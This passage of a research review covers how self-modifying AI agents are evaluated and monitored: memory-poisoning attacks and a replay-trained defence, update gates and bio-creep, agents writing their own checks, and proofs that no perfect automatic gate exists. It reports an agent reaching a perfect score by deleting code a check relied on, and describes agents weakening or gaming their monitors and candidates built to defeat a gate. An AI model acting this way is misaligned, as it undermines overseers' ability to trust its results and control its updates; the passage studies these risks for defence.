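This is far too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues train a small language model to predict the four labels from information available before the agent acts. In live use, the predictor scores each retrieved memory, and a larger model rewrites any that look risky.

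The predictor identified harmful memories better than a general-purpose model did when asked to find them. On three benchmarks of planted memories, the predictor caught 67%, 73% and 55% of the harmful ones, with the threshold set to flag 10% of the harmless ones. The best competitor, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, caught 53%, 56% and 40%. The predictor's precision is weak where harmful memories are rare. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of memories were harmful, so roughly four in five flagged memories would be harmless at that threshold.

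Across nine combinations of attack and benchmark, attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases without a defence and in 3% to 6% with DriftGuard. Agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks with DriftGuard. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task. Replaying every memory during live use took about 20 times as long.

The results also show that reading a stored memory is not enough to judge it, because the same memory can be harmless at one point in a task and harmful at another. On one benchmark, a standard detection score fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the predictor could not see what the agent had done so far in the task.

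Replays that change one memory at a time can miss duplicated bad instructions. If two notes contain the same bad instruction, rewriting either leaves the other in place, so the agent behaves as before and the replay labels both notes harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not capture interactions between memories, although the defence remained effective against an attack that planted three memories per task. The labels also depend on the replay restoring the tools and environment faithfully, and on the rewrite changing only the suspected instruction.

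DriftGuard uses replay to make records more informative. It reruns a sample of decisions, which is resource-intensive, and uses the results to train a model that judges the rest. These judgements are predictions, and the researchers do not guarantee that they will hold for new kinds of attack. A self-modifying agent may also use the same memory differently after rewriting itself, so its owner would need to run fresh replays from time to time to check that the model still works.

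### Failures that followed memories of failure

Li and Zhu found an association that shows how easily a log can mislead. They tested agents in a simulated bank, using three methods of learning from practice tasks. They gave each method the same records of 22 practice runs and kept the test tasks sealed until learning had finished. They repeated the process three times. With ReasoningBank, the agent corrected 25 failures and introduced 9 new ones, which raised the success rate from 74.1% to 85.9%.

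For each test task, the agent retrieved the lessons from one practice run. The agent succeeded on 94 of 101 tasks when the practice run had succeeded, but on only 22 of 34 when it had failed. All 10 failures that persisted after learning followed lessons from failed runs. The failure rate was 5.1 times as high with lessons from failed runs as with lessons from successful ones, which gives a sensitivity E-value of 9.7. An analyst with only these numbers might conclude that agents should not learn from their failures.

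Li and Zhu decline to draw that conclusion because the agent retrieves lessons by similarity. A hard task resembles earlier hard tasks, which the agent tended to fail, so difficulty could explain both why the agent retrieved the lessons and why it failed the new task.

Their paired design supports this explanation. A persistent failure is one that also occurred when the agent had no memory. Setting those 10 aside leaves 2 new failures in 34 tasks (about 6%) with lessons from failed runs, and 7 in 101 (about 7%) with lessons from successful ones. Lessons from failed runs therefore did not introduce new failures more often, but they may still have prevented the agent from fixing old ones. Rerunning the 34 tasks without those lessons, and again with lessons from a successful run, would help settle this.

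A different comparison in the audit did isolate a cause. With Agent Workflow Memory, the agent's task success rate fell to 31.9%, and the success rate of attacks on it fell from 49.6% to 19.5%. The cause was formatting tags in the stored workflows, which came from a system where agents write their actions as text. The agent copied this format in 380 of 540 runs, and in those 380 it used no tools. From the logs alone, stored workflows seemed to make an agent less capable but safer. When the researchers removed only the tags and reran the tasks, the agent succeeded on 75.6% of them and attacks on it succeeded 57.5% of the time. They chose this test after seeing the first results, but a 44-point rise in task success is hard to attribute to chance.

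The episode also shows that replays can mislead, because a small mismatch between an agent and its test environment can look like the effect of a modification. Before relying on a replay, a company should check that the old version performs as well in it as it did in live use.

Rerunning a finished version also tests only that version. With a third method, SkillOpt, the attack success rate changed by −7.4, +7.3 and +10.4 points in the three repetitions of the learning process. To judge a method of self-modification, researchers have to repeat the modification as well as the test.

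### Customers, changed environments and live randomisation

A company's customers can't be returned to their starting state after every run, as the simulated bank could. If the new version of the ticket agent asks a question that the old one never asked, the log won't contain the customer's answer. A language model could play the customer, but the result would then depend on how well it imitates real customers. Starting every ticket from saved code also removes the effect of each patch on later tickets. If the main harm of hasty patches is that they cause new bugs the next month, the replay will miss it.

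Some replays are also impossible because the old environment or language model is no longer available. Ye and colleagues had to drop tasks from one benchmark because the websites had changed. A company cannot replay an old version of an agent once the provider has withdrawn the language model it used.

A live randomised comparison avoids much of this. The company assigns each new ticket to the old or new version at random, so difficulty and every unrecorded factor balance out on average, and the customers and their replies are real. But if both versions work on the same code, a bad patch from one can create a ticket for the other. Assigning whole customers, each with separate code and a separate agent memory, prevents this but makes the comparison less precise, because a company with 40 customers then has only 40 units to randomise, however many tickets they send.

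A company also has to start live randomisation before it knows whether anyone will question a rewrite's effects. If a rewrite reached every customer at once in March, only the logs remain for studying it. The company could leave a tenth of its customers on the old version for a month after each rewrite, but an agent that rewrites itself every 100 tickets would soon have dozens of versions in service.

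### Predictions that change their own outcomes

The same problem is harder in medicine. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) studies models that predict how likely a patient is to suffer a complication under standard care. If the model predicts a high risk, doctors may give extra treatment that prevents the complication, and nobody then knows whether the prediction was right. When a prediction changes the outcome it was about, this is called performativity.

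A hospital could check the model using only patients who received standard care, but that group changes as doctors act on the model's predictions. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 10% risk of a complication and another 100 a 50% risk. If all 200 receive standard care, 60 of them, or 30%, suffer the complication. Once doctors trust the model and give extra treatment to 80 of the high-risk patients, 120 remain on standard care. About 20 of those suffer the complication, so the rate falls to 17% even though neither the model nor the disease has changed.

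Feng and colleagues correct for this by comparing patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, half the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 50% suffer the complication, so the prediction still looks accurate. Their monitor, a form of CUSUM, adds up the gaps between outcomes and predictions. Its alarm threshold allows for a changing mix of patients and an uncertain baseline.

The correction requires one of two assumptions. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that patients with the same predicted risk and the same values of the monitor's other variables are equally likely to get extra treatment whether or not they would have had the complication without it. This assumption fails if doctors notice something about a patient that is missing from the records.

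The alternative assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to use such knowledge as long as its effect stays the same. Suppose they choose the sicker patients for treatment, so that only 40% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 50% suffer the complication. If the true risk rises from 50% to 60%, the observed rate should rise from 40% to 50%. Both observed rates are ten points too low, but the monitor would still measure the full increase. If doctors instead get better at choosing the sicker patients, the observed rate will fall and may trigger an alarm even though the model works as well as before.

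Trust in the model can also slow detection. In simulations where the model's accuracy fell most for high-risk patients, greater trust delayed the alarm because fewer of those patients went untreated. A competing method gives extra weight to the high-risk patients who go untreated. At the highest level of trust, it detected no decline, even though the researchers supplied it with the true treatment probabilities.

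Feng and colleagues also applied their monitor to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using a registry of 2,434 patients and assuming conditional exchangeability. With the model fixed, the monitor raised an alarm in late 2020. Possible causes included new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic and the effects of COVID-19 itself. The monitor could not distinguish between these causes, and a change in who received the drugs could also have violated conditional exchangeability.

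The ticket agent creates the same problem when it expects to fail at a ticket and passes it to a human engineer. But unlike a hospital, the company can have a copy of the agent attempt those tickets in an isolated environment and score its patches without showing them to any customer. Even a small random sample of those tickets would show whether the agent's predictions of failure are still accurate.

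### Judging the same modifications both ways

An experiment could measure how far analysts can trust logs and replays. For each of, say, 40 modifications, a company would randomly assign some customers to the old or new version. It would switch a separate group of similar customers to the new version all at once, as companies usually do. Analysts would estimate each modification's effect and calculate their sensitivity measures using only the second group's logs. Another team would replay saved tasks through both versions.

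The 40 should include modifications with no effect and some that the agent made after an unusually bad week, because log estimates are most likely to be wrong in those cases. If the log estimates pointed in the right direction for 36 of the 40, the true rate of agreement could be between about 76% and 97%. The company could also check whether randomisation confirmed effects with high E-values or robustness values more often than the others. If it did not, those measures would be of little use as a filter.

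Replay might match the live results closely for changes to how the agent edits code, but poorly for changes to how it questions customers. In that case the company could rely on replay for the first kind of change and save live randomisation for the second.

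## Whether safe steps add up to a safe sequence

A company could measure the effect of every modification accurately and still end up with a worse agent. If a gate allows each version of the ticket agent to score up to two points lower than the last, the score can fall by twenty points over ten replacements. Applying the same two-point limit to the difference between each version and one fixed reference keeps the total loss within two points.

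### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each trial compares its new drug with the most recent one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in diagnostic programs that learn from new data. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only programs that stayed fixed afterwards, but it had just proposed letting companies deploy updates automatically under rules agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated several such rules, measuring each program by its sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). They counted an update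 as acceptable if it improved at least one measure and worsened neither by more than five percentage points.

In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures swapped roles each time. Every update was acceptable relative to the version before it, but any two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the company started with a weak program. Its proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternately declined and improved for ten rounds at a time. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of 50 runs. Specificity was almost the same.

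| Approval policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When new versions were compared only with the latest one, performance fell by about seven points in the steady-decline simulation. Comparing them only with the first version prevented that loss but did badly in the other simulation, where it approved more than 40 versions. The first version was so weak there that later ones could lose most of their gains and still pass. A fixed reference therefore protects an agent's original performance but not its later improvements.

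Comparing each new update with every approved version worked in both simulations. This policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds, and once a test is old enough, its share of that allowance can be used again. A limit covering the program's whole lifetime would end up blocking almost every update as its allowance ran out. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

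They also tested a variant that gives a company more allowance whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Rewarding approval alone would be easy to exploit, because a company could alternate between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

The stricter policies slow real progress a little. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, average sensitivity over the run was 79.0% with no checks, 77.1% when proposals were compared with the latest approved version, and 75.3% when they were compared with every approved version. The simulations do not show how common bio-creep is, because Feng and colleagues designed the two in the table to make the policies fail.

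### Moving the reference version

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a framework called Evidence-Governed Evolution, whose gate uses both kinds of comparison. Before testing, the owner lists which abilities the agent should improve and which it must keep. A candidate has to beat the incumbent by a set amount on at least one of the abilities to improve, and may fall only slightly below a fixed reference version on every protected ability. A candidate that passes handles a limited share of live work before the owner adopts it fully.

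The owner can replace the reference, but only after a bridge test, which compares the new reference with the old one on fresh tasks. Each bridge test has its own permitted loss, ρ. If ε is the permitted loss relative to the current reference, and the owner has replaced the reference K times, then

loss relative to the original reference ≤ ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

The proof adds up the differences between neighbouring references. If the ticket agent may fall two points below its current reference, and three bridge tests each allowed a one-point loss, the agent can be at most five points worse than the original. The protection is weak if the reference changes often. If the owner replaced the reference after every rewrite and allowed a two-point loss each time, bio-creep would return.

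Moving the reference can also protect gains. Suppose the agent's score on a protected ability rises from 80% to 90%. With a two-point margin, the old reference would let the score fall to 78%, but a new reference at 90% would let it fall only to 88%. This addresses the weakness of the fixed reference in Feng and colleagues' second simulation.

The tests need a lot of data. Lonkar calculates that about 158,000 tasks per measure, most of them to check the evaluator, are enough for the tenth test in a series, assuming three measures, an overall error limit of 5%, and a true effect ten points above the threshold. This is a worst-case figure, and a more efficient test could need fewer. A bridge test counts as one more test in the same series, so it has to meet the same standard.

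Lonkar tested the framework only in simulation, without a real agent. In the main simulation, no candidate changed a protected ability and the reference never changed, so the case for bridge tests rests entirely on the proof.

### When guaranteed gains accumulate

Cai and colleagues prove a more optimistic result. Before each adoption, their gate calculates a lower bound on the candidate's gain. If the probability that any of these bounds is wrong is at most 5% over the whole run, then with at least 95% probability

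total gain ≥ sum of the guaranteed gains of all adopted updates

If three updates are guaranteed to improve an agent's score by at least two, one and three points, together they improve it by at least six. This holds even if the updates depend on one another, because the proof only adds up their gains and their probabilities of error. However, the scoring rule and the mix of tasks must stay the same, and each update must be validly measured against the version it replaces.

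The theorem also limits how long such progress can last. An agent that starts at 80% can adopt at most ten updates with a guaranteed gain of two points each, because its score cannot exceed 100%. If the gate reported an eleventh, at least one of its guarantees would be false.

Bio-creep can still occur in part of the work while the average rises. Suppose 70% of tickets concern the company's website and 30% its payment system. Each rewrite raises the success rate by three points on website tickets and lowers it by two on payment tickets, so the overall rate rises by 1.5 points. After ten rewrites, the overall success rate is 15 points higher, but the rate on payment tickets is 20 points lower. Every rewrite met its guarantee because the guarantees covered only the average. Making payment tickets a protected ability with a fixed reference would stop this decline.

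Reliable gains also do not guarantee further progress. Cai and colleagues construct two agents that start out identical and adopt the same successful first update. Only one of them ever finds another improvement. No test of the first update could distinguish them, because they differ only in what later rewrites do.

### A score that rises while performance falls

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a series of updates in which the gate's score rises every time and true performance falls every time. The gate scores each task under a time limit, while the true score also counts tasks that the agent completes later. There are 2*k* tasks. The first version solves all of them, but too slowly for the gate to count any. Each update makes one slow success fast and turns another into a failure. After *k* updates, the gate's score has risen from 0 to *k*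 and the true score has fallen from 2*k* to *k*. With ten tasks, *k* is 5:

| Updates so far | Fast successes | Slow successes | Failures | Gate's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ticket agent could get worse in the same way if its test suite stopped after ten minutes but customers were happy to wait an hour. Rewrites that replaced careful debugging with quick patches would raise its test score but leave more bugs unfixed, even if the agent was not trying to deceive the gate.

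This does not contradict Cai and colleagues' theorem. If the objective is the number of tasks solved within the time limit, the agent improves from 0 to 5, as the theorem guarantees. Moser and colleagues also track a different objective, which the gate never measures. A fixed reference would not help if it used the same time limit, because the last version solves five more tasks than the first within that limit.

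Cai and colleagues also show when a gain in the measured score means a gain for users. If the measured score never differs from an output's true value to users by more than *e*, a measured gain of *g* means a true gain of at least *g* − 2*e*. Over a series of updates, 2*e* is deducted only once because only the first and last versions matter, so a small evaluator error does not grow with each update. In Moser and colleagues' example, however, a slow success is worth 1 and the gate scores it as 0. With *e* equal to 1, the deduction is larger than any possible gain, so the result does not guarantee any true improvement.

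Here, the true score cannot fall below the gate's score, because every task solved within the time limit counts towards both. The two are equal after five updates, and any further rise in the gate's score would be a real improvement. There is no such lower limit when an evaluator accepts wrong answers, such as patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping a short time limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. The repeat has to include an old version. In the example, the final version solves five tasks under either limit, so testing it alone would not reveal a problem. The first version would solve all ten under the longer limit. That limit must also be long enough for slow but successful runs to finish.

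More frequent checks do not always keep the loss small. In the example, the agent loses one task per update, but the gate would also accept a single update that made one task fast and broke the other nine. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast true performance can fall when an agent adapts its proposals to the schedule of longer evaluations.

### Tasks that change along the way

Cai and colleagues extend their theorem to tasks that change over time by subtracting the size of each change from the guaranteed gains. They measure the size of a change by total variation, the smallest share of tasks that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. In the earlier example, hard tickets fell from half of all tickets to a sixth. The total variation is one third, so the theorem subtracts 33 points from the guaranteed gain. Few series of updates could make up for that loss.

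The deduction is large because it allows for an agent that always succeeds on one kind of ticket and always fails on the other. The ticket agent resolves 95% of easy tickets and 65% of hard ones, so if a third of the tickets shift from one kind to the other, its overall rate changes by only 10 points. A company that knows the agent's success rate for each kind of ticket can use this smaller deduction. It can also run the latest version and the reference version on the current tickets to see whether the agent or the work has changed.

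Sometimes the update itself changes the tasks. Customers may send harder tickets to an agent that has become more capable, or a hasty patch may create new bugs. Cai and colleagues subtract this effect as well, but the company needs a limit on the size of the effect before adopting the update, so it can't rely on tickets that arrive afterwards.

Bio-creep can return when tasks change, even under the policy that compares a candidate with every approved version. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse than the current program on average but better at certain times. Under this policy, sensitivity ended at 63%, while the first version would have reached 77%. The gap averaged only about 2.5 points over the whole run, so much of the final difference came from when the simulation stopped. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary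 settings* (2020), notes that such methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same.

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes how an agent that optimises only for its current tasks can also damage abilities it acquired on earlier ones. If no payment tickets arrive for six months, for example, the agent could forget how to handle them, and a gate that tests only recent tickets would not detect the loss. The test set for protected abilities therefore has to include old kinds of task that may return.

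### An experiment on long series of updates

There is still little evidence from long runs of real agents, but some of it is worrying. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed an agent that learned from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps. The success rate of attacks on it rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its initial level. The paper concludes that the rise was not random, but it was a small change in one agent. An unusually low first measurement could also make every later one look high.

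*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) ran agents through 800 simulated household tasks they had previously failed. With one combination of model and learning method, the agent learned to complete some of those tasks but got worse at separate tasks. With another combination, performance on the separate tasks levelled off. Anyone measuring success only on the practised tasks would have seen what looked like steady progress.

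An average over several runs can also hide serious losses of ability. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that these losses were concentrated in a small number of runs, so the average could improve while a few agents became much worse. An experiment therefore needs many separate runs to show how often this happens.

Researchers could start 40 copies of the ticket agent from the same version and let each rewrite itself 50 times, using an ordinary gate with a fast test suite and saving every version. They would then run each copy's first and last versions on 500 tickets that neither the agent nor the gate had used, with a long time limit and human review of the patches. These tickets should include old and new kinds of work. If the gate's evaluator changes during a run, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests scoring the same saved versions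 with the old evaluator, the new one and a protected reference.

If both the gate's score and the independent score rose, the result matches what Cai and colleagues describe. If the gate's score rose but the independent score fell, it matches what Moser and colleagues describe. If both fell, the cause could be bio-creep. Repeating the experiment with a gate that also uses a fixed reference would show how much the reference helps. Lonkar proposes a similar comparison for a future study.

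With 500 tickets, the researchers could measure each copy's change to within about five points, and chance alone would make about one in 40 unchanged copies appear to decline by more than that. If no copy declined, the true share of agents that decline could still be as high as 7%. The final evaluation would take 40,000 runs for each gate. At about three cents per run, roughly what Ye and colleagues paid for web tasks, each gate would cost around $1,200, although longer time limits and human review would add considerably to that.

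## Whether an agent can write and hold its own monitor

The ticket agent can rewrite its instructions, so a company could also ask it to write the checks that warn when those instructions stop working. The agent has just read and edited the code, so it should be well placed to list what the code relies on. If it adds a rule that depends on the layout of a bug report, it can also add a check on that layout. An outside monitor, such as Narayanan and Nagaraj's, needs a new baseline after each rewrite.

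An agent that writes its own monitor may leave out the check that matters, weaken a check that gets in its way, or learn to pass a check without doing the work. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached a perfect score by deleting the code that a check depended on. A company could let the agent write the checks, then store them where the agent cannot change them. Whether that is enough depends on how good the agent's checks are and how far it can adapt to a check it can read but not edit.

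### Checks that agents write for their own programs

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tests whether agents write checks that detect the failures of their own programs. Each agent wrote a program to carry out a task without calling a language model at every step, then ran it, studied the failures and revised the code until the program scored well. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote most of the programs. The paper repeats parts of the study with Claude Code and five open models.

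The tasks came from five domains. Seaquest and Kangaroo are arcade games, and Craftax is an open-ended survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers for a simulated web service. In AppWorld, the program compiles a daily report from simulated apps.

Some of the program formats required checks, and their instructions told the agent to write down every assumption its rules relied on, with a check for each. The checks ran at every step and could confirm the assumption, contradict it or give no verdict. In most domains, an assumption triggered an alarm once it had at least three contradictions and more contradictions than confirmations.

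Cao and colleagues then froze each program and changed its environment, for instance by altering what an action does or how an app formats its dates. Separate Codex sessions that had not seen the programs wrote all but nine of the changes, and the researchers kept a change only if the task was still possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance, and counted the failure as missed if the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than five of ten episodes.

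Two outside monitors served as comparisons for the agents' own checks. The outcome rule raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual average. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary episodes and raises an alarm when the program leaves those ranges. The table covers the Codex programs that had checks.

| Domain | Failures | Misses, own checks | Misses, outcome rule | Misses, general monitor | General monitor's alarms on changed cases where the program still worked |
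|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

In four of the five domains, the agents' own checks missed more than half of the failures. Other models' checks did no better overall. Checks from six of these models missed 65% of failures in service autoscaling, and checks from three open models missed 82% in AppWorld.

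The general monitor caught far more failures in the first three domains, but it mostly detects change, whether harmful or not. In Craftax it raised alarms on 68% of days when nothing had changed, so its perfect detection there is worthless. The outcome rule distinguished failures from harmless changes better, raising alarms in at most 11% of cases where the program still worked after a change. However, it needs an outcome that the program can observe, and an AppWorld program cannot check whether its report is correct.

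The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used few programs and few kinds of change. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures among the Seaquest programs in the main set, with or without checks. Cao and colleagues pooled the author models and calculated intervals that allow for the small number of changes. The share of failures that the checks missed could be as low as 40% in Seaquest, 44% in service autoscaling and 8% in Kangaroo. The share is clearly above half only in AppWorld, where the interval runs from 73% to 93%.

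### A correct check that gave no verdict

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers. One Codex program included a check that touching a diver adds one to the number on board. Cao and colleagues then made divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never touched a diver again, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, with no alarm in any of the ten episodes.

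The ticket agent could make the same mistake by checking that every patch it submits passes the tests. If a permissions change stops it from submitting patches, the check has nothing to examine and raises no alarm.

Better coverage would have caught most of the failures. Cao and colleagues kept the programs fixed and added checks on 32 randomly chosen statistics from the records. The share of failures missed fell to 4% in Seaquest and service autoscaling and 15% in Kangaroo. Recording how often each check confirmed its assumption also helped. In Seaquest, an alarm for unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of failures, but one that also covered unusual numbers of confirmations missed only 15%. It would have flagged the diver check, whose confirmations dropped to zero. They chose these alarm settings using the same Seaquest data, which biases the 15% figure downward. The same settings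 missed 11% to 20% of failures on other groups of Codex programs and 48% on the six other models' programs.

The study provides little evidence that writing a program makes an agent better at monitoring it. Two models judged whether the author had written down the assumption that later broke. For programs with declared assumptions, one rater found it in 40% of failing cases and the other in 51%. Cao and colleagues also asked for a separate monitor after the Seaquest programs were finished. Monitors written by the original author missed 25% of failures, and those written by a fresh session of the same model missed 27%. Both did much better than the checks written during development, so the timing and wording of the request seem to matter more than having written the program.

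### Telling the agent what its checks are for

Cao and colleagues then added one paragraph to the instructions, explaining that the program would run unattended, that the environment might change without warning, and that only a failed check could call the agent back to repair the program. With new Codex programs, the share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld.

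All 16 of the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the 16 programs written under the standard instructions did. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures, so their other checks were no better than before. In AppWorld, where the program cannot observe its success, the agent wrote checks that read the same information in independent ways and compared the answers.

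The drawbacks were modest. In Seaquest, false alarms rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged episodes. In AppWorld, the programs became almost three times as long, and the share of correct reports on days without a change fell from 100% to 96%.

It is unclear which part of the paragraph made the difference. The paragraph explained the purpose, but it also told the agent to write checks that fail whenever the program can no longer achieve its mission for any reason, which is close to asking for a progress check. In AppWorld, the standard instructions already said that the program ran unattended and that a failed check raised an alarm, so this information alone was not enough.

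The paragraph did much less for open models. In AppWorld, it reduced the share of failures that Qwen3.8-27B missed only from 94% to 84%. The share rose from 86% to 100% for Gemma-4-31B and from 51% to 87% for Mistral-Medium-3.5. Mistral's 51% is misleading because half of its programs without the paragraph raised an alarm every day.

Asking for more checks did not work either. When Cao and colleagues told Codex to record every kind of object in Seaquest and the range of every number, its monitors caught every failure but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes.

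### Repairs that nobody requested

A missed failure matters most when the agent could have fixed it. Cao and colleagues therefore called back the agent that wrote the program after every failure, whether or not an alarm had gone off, without telling it what had changed. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks. After repair, the Seaquest programs recovered from 5% to 81% of their original performance.

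The repairs barely helped with other changes. Repaired AppWorld programs were right on 48% of days under those changes, compared with 47% before, so each new change would need another call to the agent. Weaker models also failed to repair many of their programs. In service autoscaling, only about one in ten failures of Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B was one that the checks missed and the agent repaired when the researchers called it.

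To estimate how much late calls reduce task performance, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day four and the agent could make one repair. The table shows the share of the original task performance that Codex programs with checks kept over the ten days.

| What called the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 37% |
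| The program's own checks | 46% | 56% |
| The general monitor | 81% | 83% |
| A call on the day of the change | 86% | 83% |

A perfect repairer that still relied on the program's own checks would have added only one point in Seaquest and three in service autoscaling. False alarms were part of the problem in Seaquest, where the checks used up the only repair before anything had changed in 24 of 61 deployments. If false alarms had not used up the repair, the program's own checks would have kept 60% of the original performance.

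The general monitor's unnecessary calls also take up work time. In service autoscaling, with harmless changes included, the monitor remained the better choice unless each repair session used up more than 3.7 days of work.

### Failed predictions and a fixed author

Cao and colleagues registered 120 predictions before running the relevant sessions or analyses. The results confirmed 69 of them, contradicted 36 and could not settle 14. The remaining prediction was right for all but one of the five models that wrote programs. In two of the failed predictions, the agents did better than expected. The researchers had expected Codex, even after reading the paragraph about purpose, to miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld.

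The researchers also wrongly expected a different language model, GLM-5.2, to do almost as well as the general monitor when it read daily summaries and decided when to call the agent. In 57% of the failing Codex deployments, it called for a repair before anything had changed.

Cao and colleagues had registered two definitions of failure for the AppWorld study, but these produced too few failures, so they chose a third after seeing those results. To check the result, they registered the third definition and repeated the study with 16 new Codex programs, whose checks missed 95% of failures. The choice of definition is therefore unlikely to explain the original miss rate of 89%.

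The author model stayed fixed throughout the study, and the agents improved task programs without changing themselves. The procedure selected new versions on task performance alone, with no reward for good checks. The study therefore shows that agents omit important checks, but it does not show whether a self-modifying agent would weaken its checks over many rewrites. In service autoscaling, the checks improved over three generations, with misses falling from 95% to 79% and then 64%. An agent under pressure to avoid false alarms might instead make its checks worse. A direct test would let one group of agents edit their old checks, let another group only add new ones, and compare their detection rates after fifty rewrites.

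### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

Better checks cannot remove every possible failure. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every true improvement and nothing else, if candidates may run for any length of time and their behaviour may depend on the gate's decision.

Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and otherwise scores 0. Suppose the incumbent stops and outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate does the following:

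1. It runs the gate to find out whether the gate accepts this very candidate.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. A program can refer to its own code like this because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about what programs can compute.

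Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, an older proof that no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what other programs do. They also show that no search procedure can always return an improvement from a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. This task seems easier than judging every candidate. Their counterexample is a list with one candidate followed only by copies of the incumbent. The candidate outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 otherwise, so the procedure fails in the same way as before.

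The theorem does not establish how often real agents would propose such candidates. It rules out only a gate that never accepts a bad change and also never rejects a good one. Either guarantee is possible alone, since a gate can reject every change to meet the first or accept every change to meet the second. The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) is consistent with the theorem because it allows a small probability of error and does not guarantee that it will accept every improvement.

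An agent that writes its own monitor has the monitor's code, so it is realistic to assume that candidates can depend on the gate. Hiding the gate makes it harder to construct a candidate that defeats it, but the agent may still learn to predict its decisions from past acceptances and rejections. Even if no agent ever finds a candidate that defeats the hidden gate, such a candidate exists, so the guarantee is still false.

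### Coin flips and time limits

Letting the gate flip coins does not avoid this limit, even though the candidate can no longer predict the gate's decision. Suppose such a gate always stops and is right at least two thirds of the time for every pair of programs. Because it always stops, there are only finitely many sequences of coin flips to check. An ordinary program could simulate them all and accept whenever the gate's probability of accepting is at least one half. That program would always be right, but Moser and colleagues have shown that no such program exists, so the coin-flipping gate cannot exist either.

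Limits on computation remove the problem. The gate considers a fixed number of candidates, limits the time for generating each one and gives each a fixed number of steps to run. It can then run them all and pick one that scores higher than the incumbent within the step limit, if there is one.

The self-referring candidate no longer works under these limits. Suppose each candidate can run for at most a million steps. To compute the gate's decision, the candidate has to run the gate, which takes more than a million steps because the gate runs candidates for up to a million steps. The candidate runs out of steps and scores 0, so the gate correctly rejects it.

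The guarantee covers only performance within the limits. Every update in the previous section's chain satisfies these conditions, even though true performance falls as the time-limited score rises. For agents that interact with an environment, Moser and colleagues also require the gate to be able to calculate the probability of every response. That is possible in a small simulation, but not for the responses of the ticket agent's customers.

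The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it does not rule out a gate that consults a person. It also does not show that the person's judgement will be correct.

### A verification layer that the agent cannot rewrite

In the framework behind SGM, Wu and colleagues separate the agent from its monitor. The agent can change its model, training procedure or task code. A protected verification layer controls the evaluator, access to the test data, the statistical test and the record of error allowances, and candidates can neither rewrite nor bypass it.

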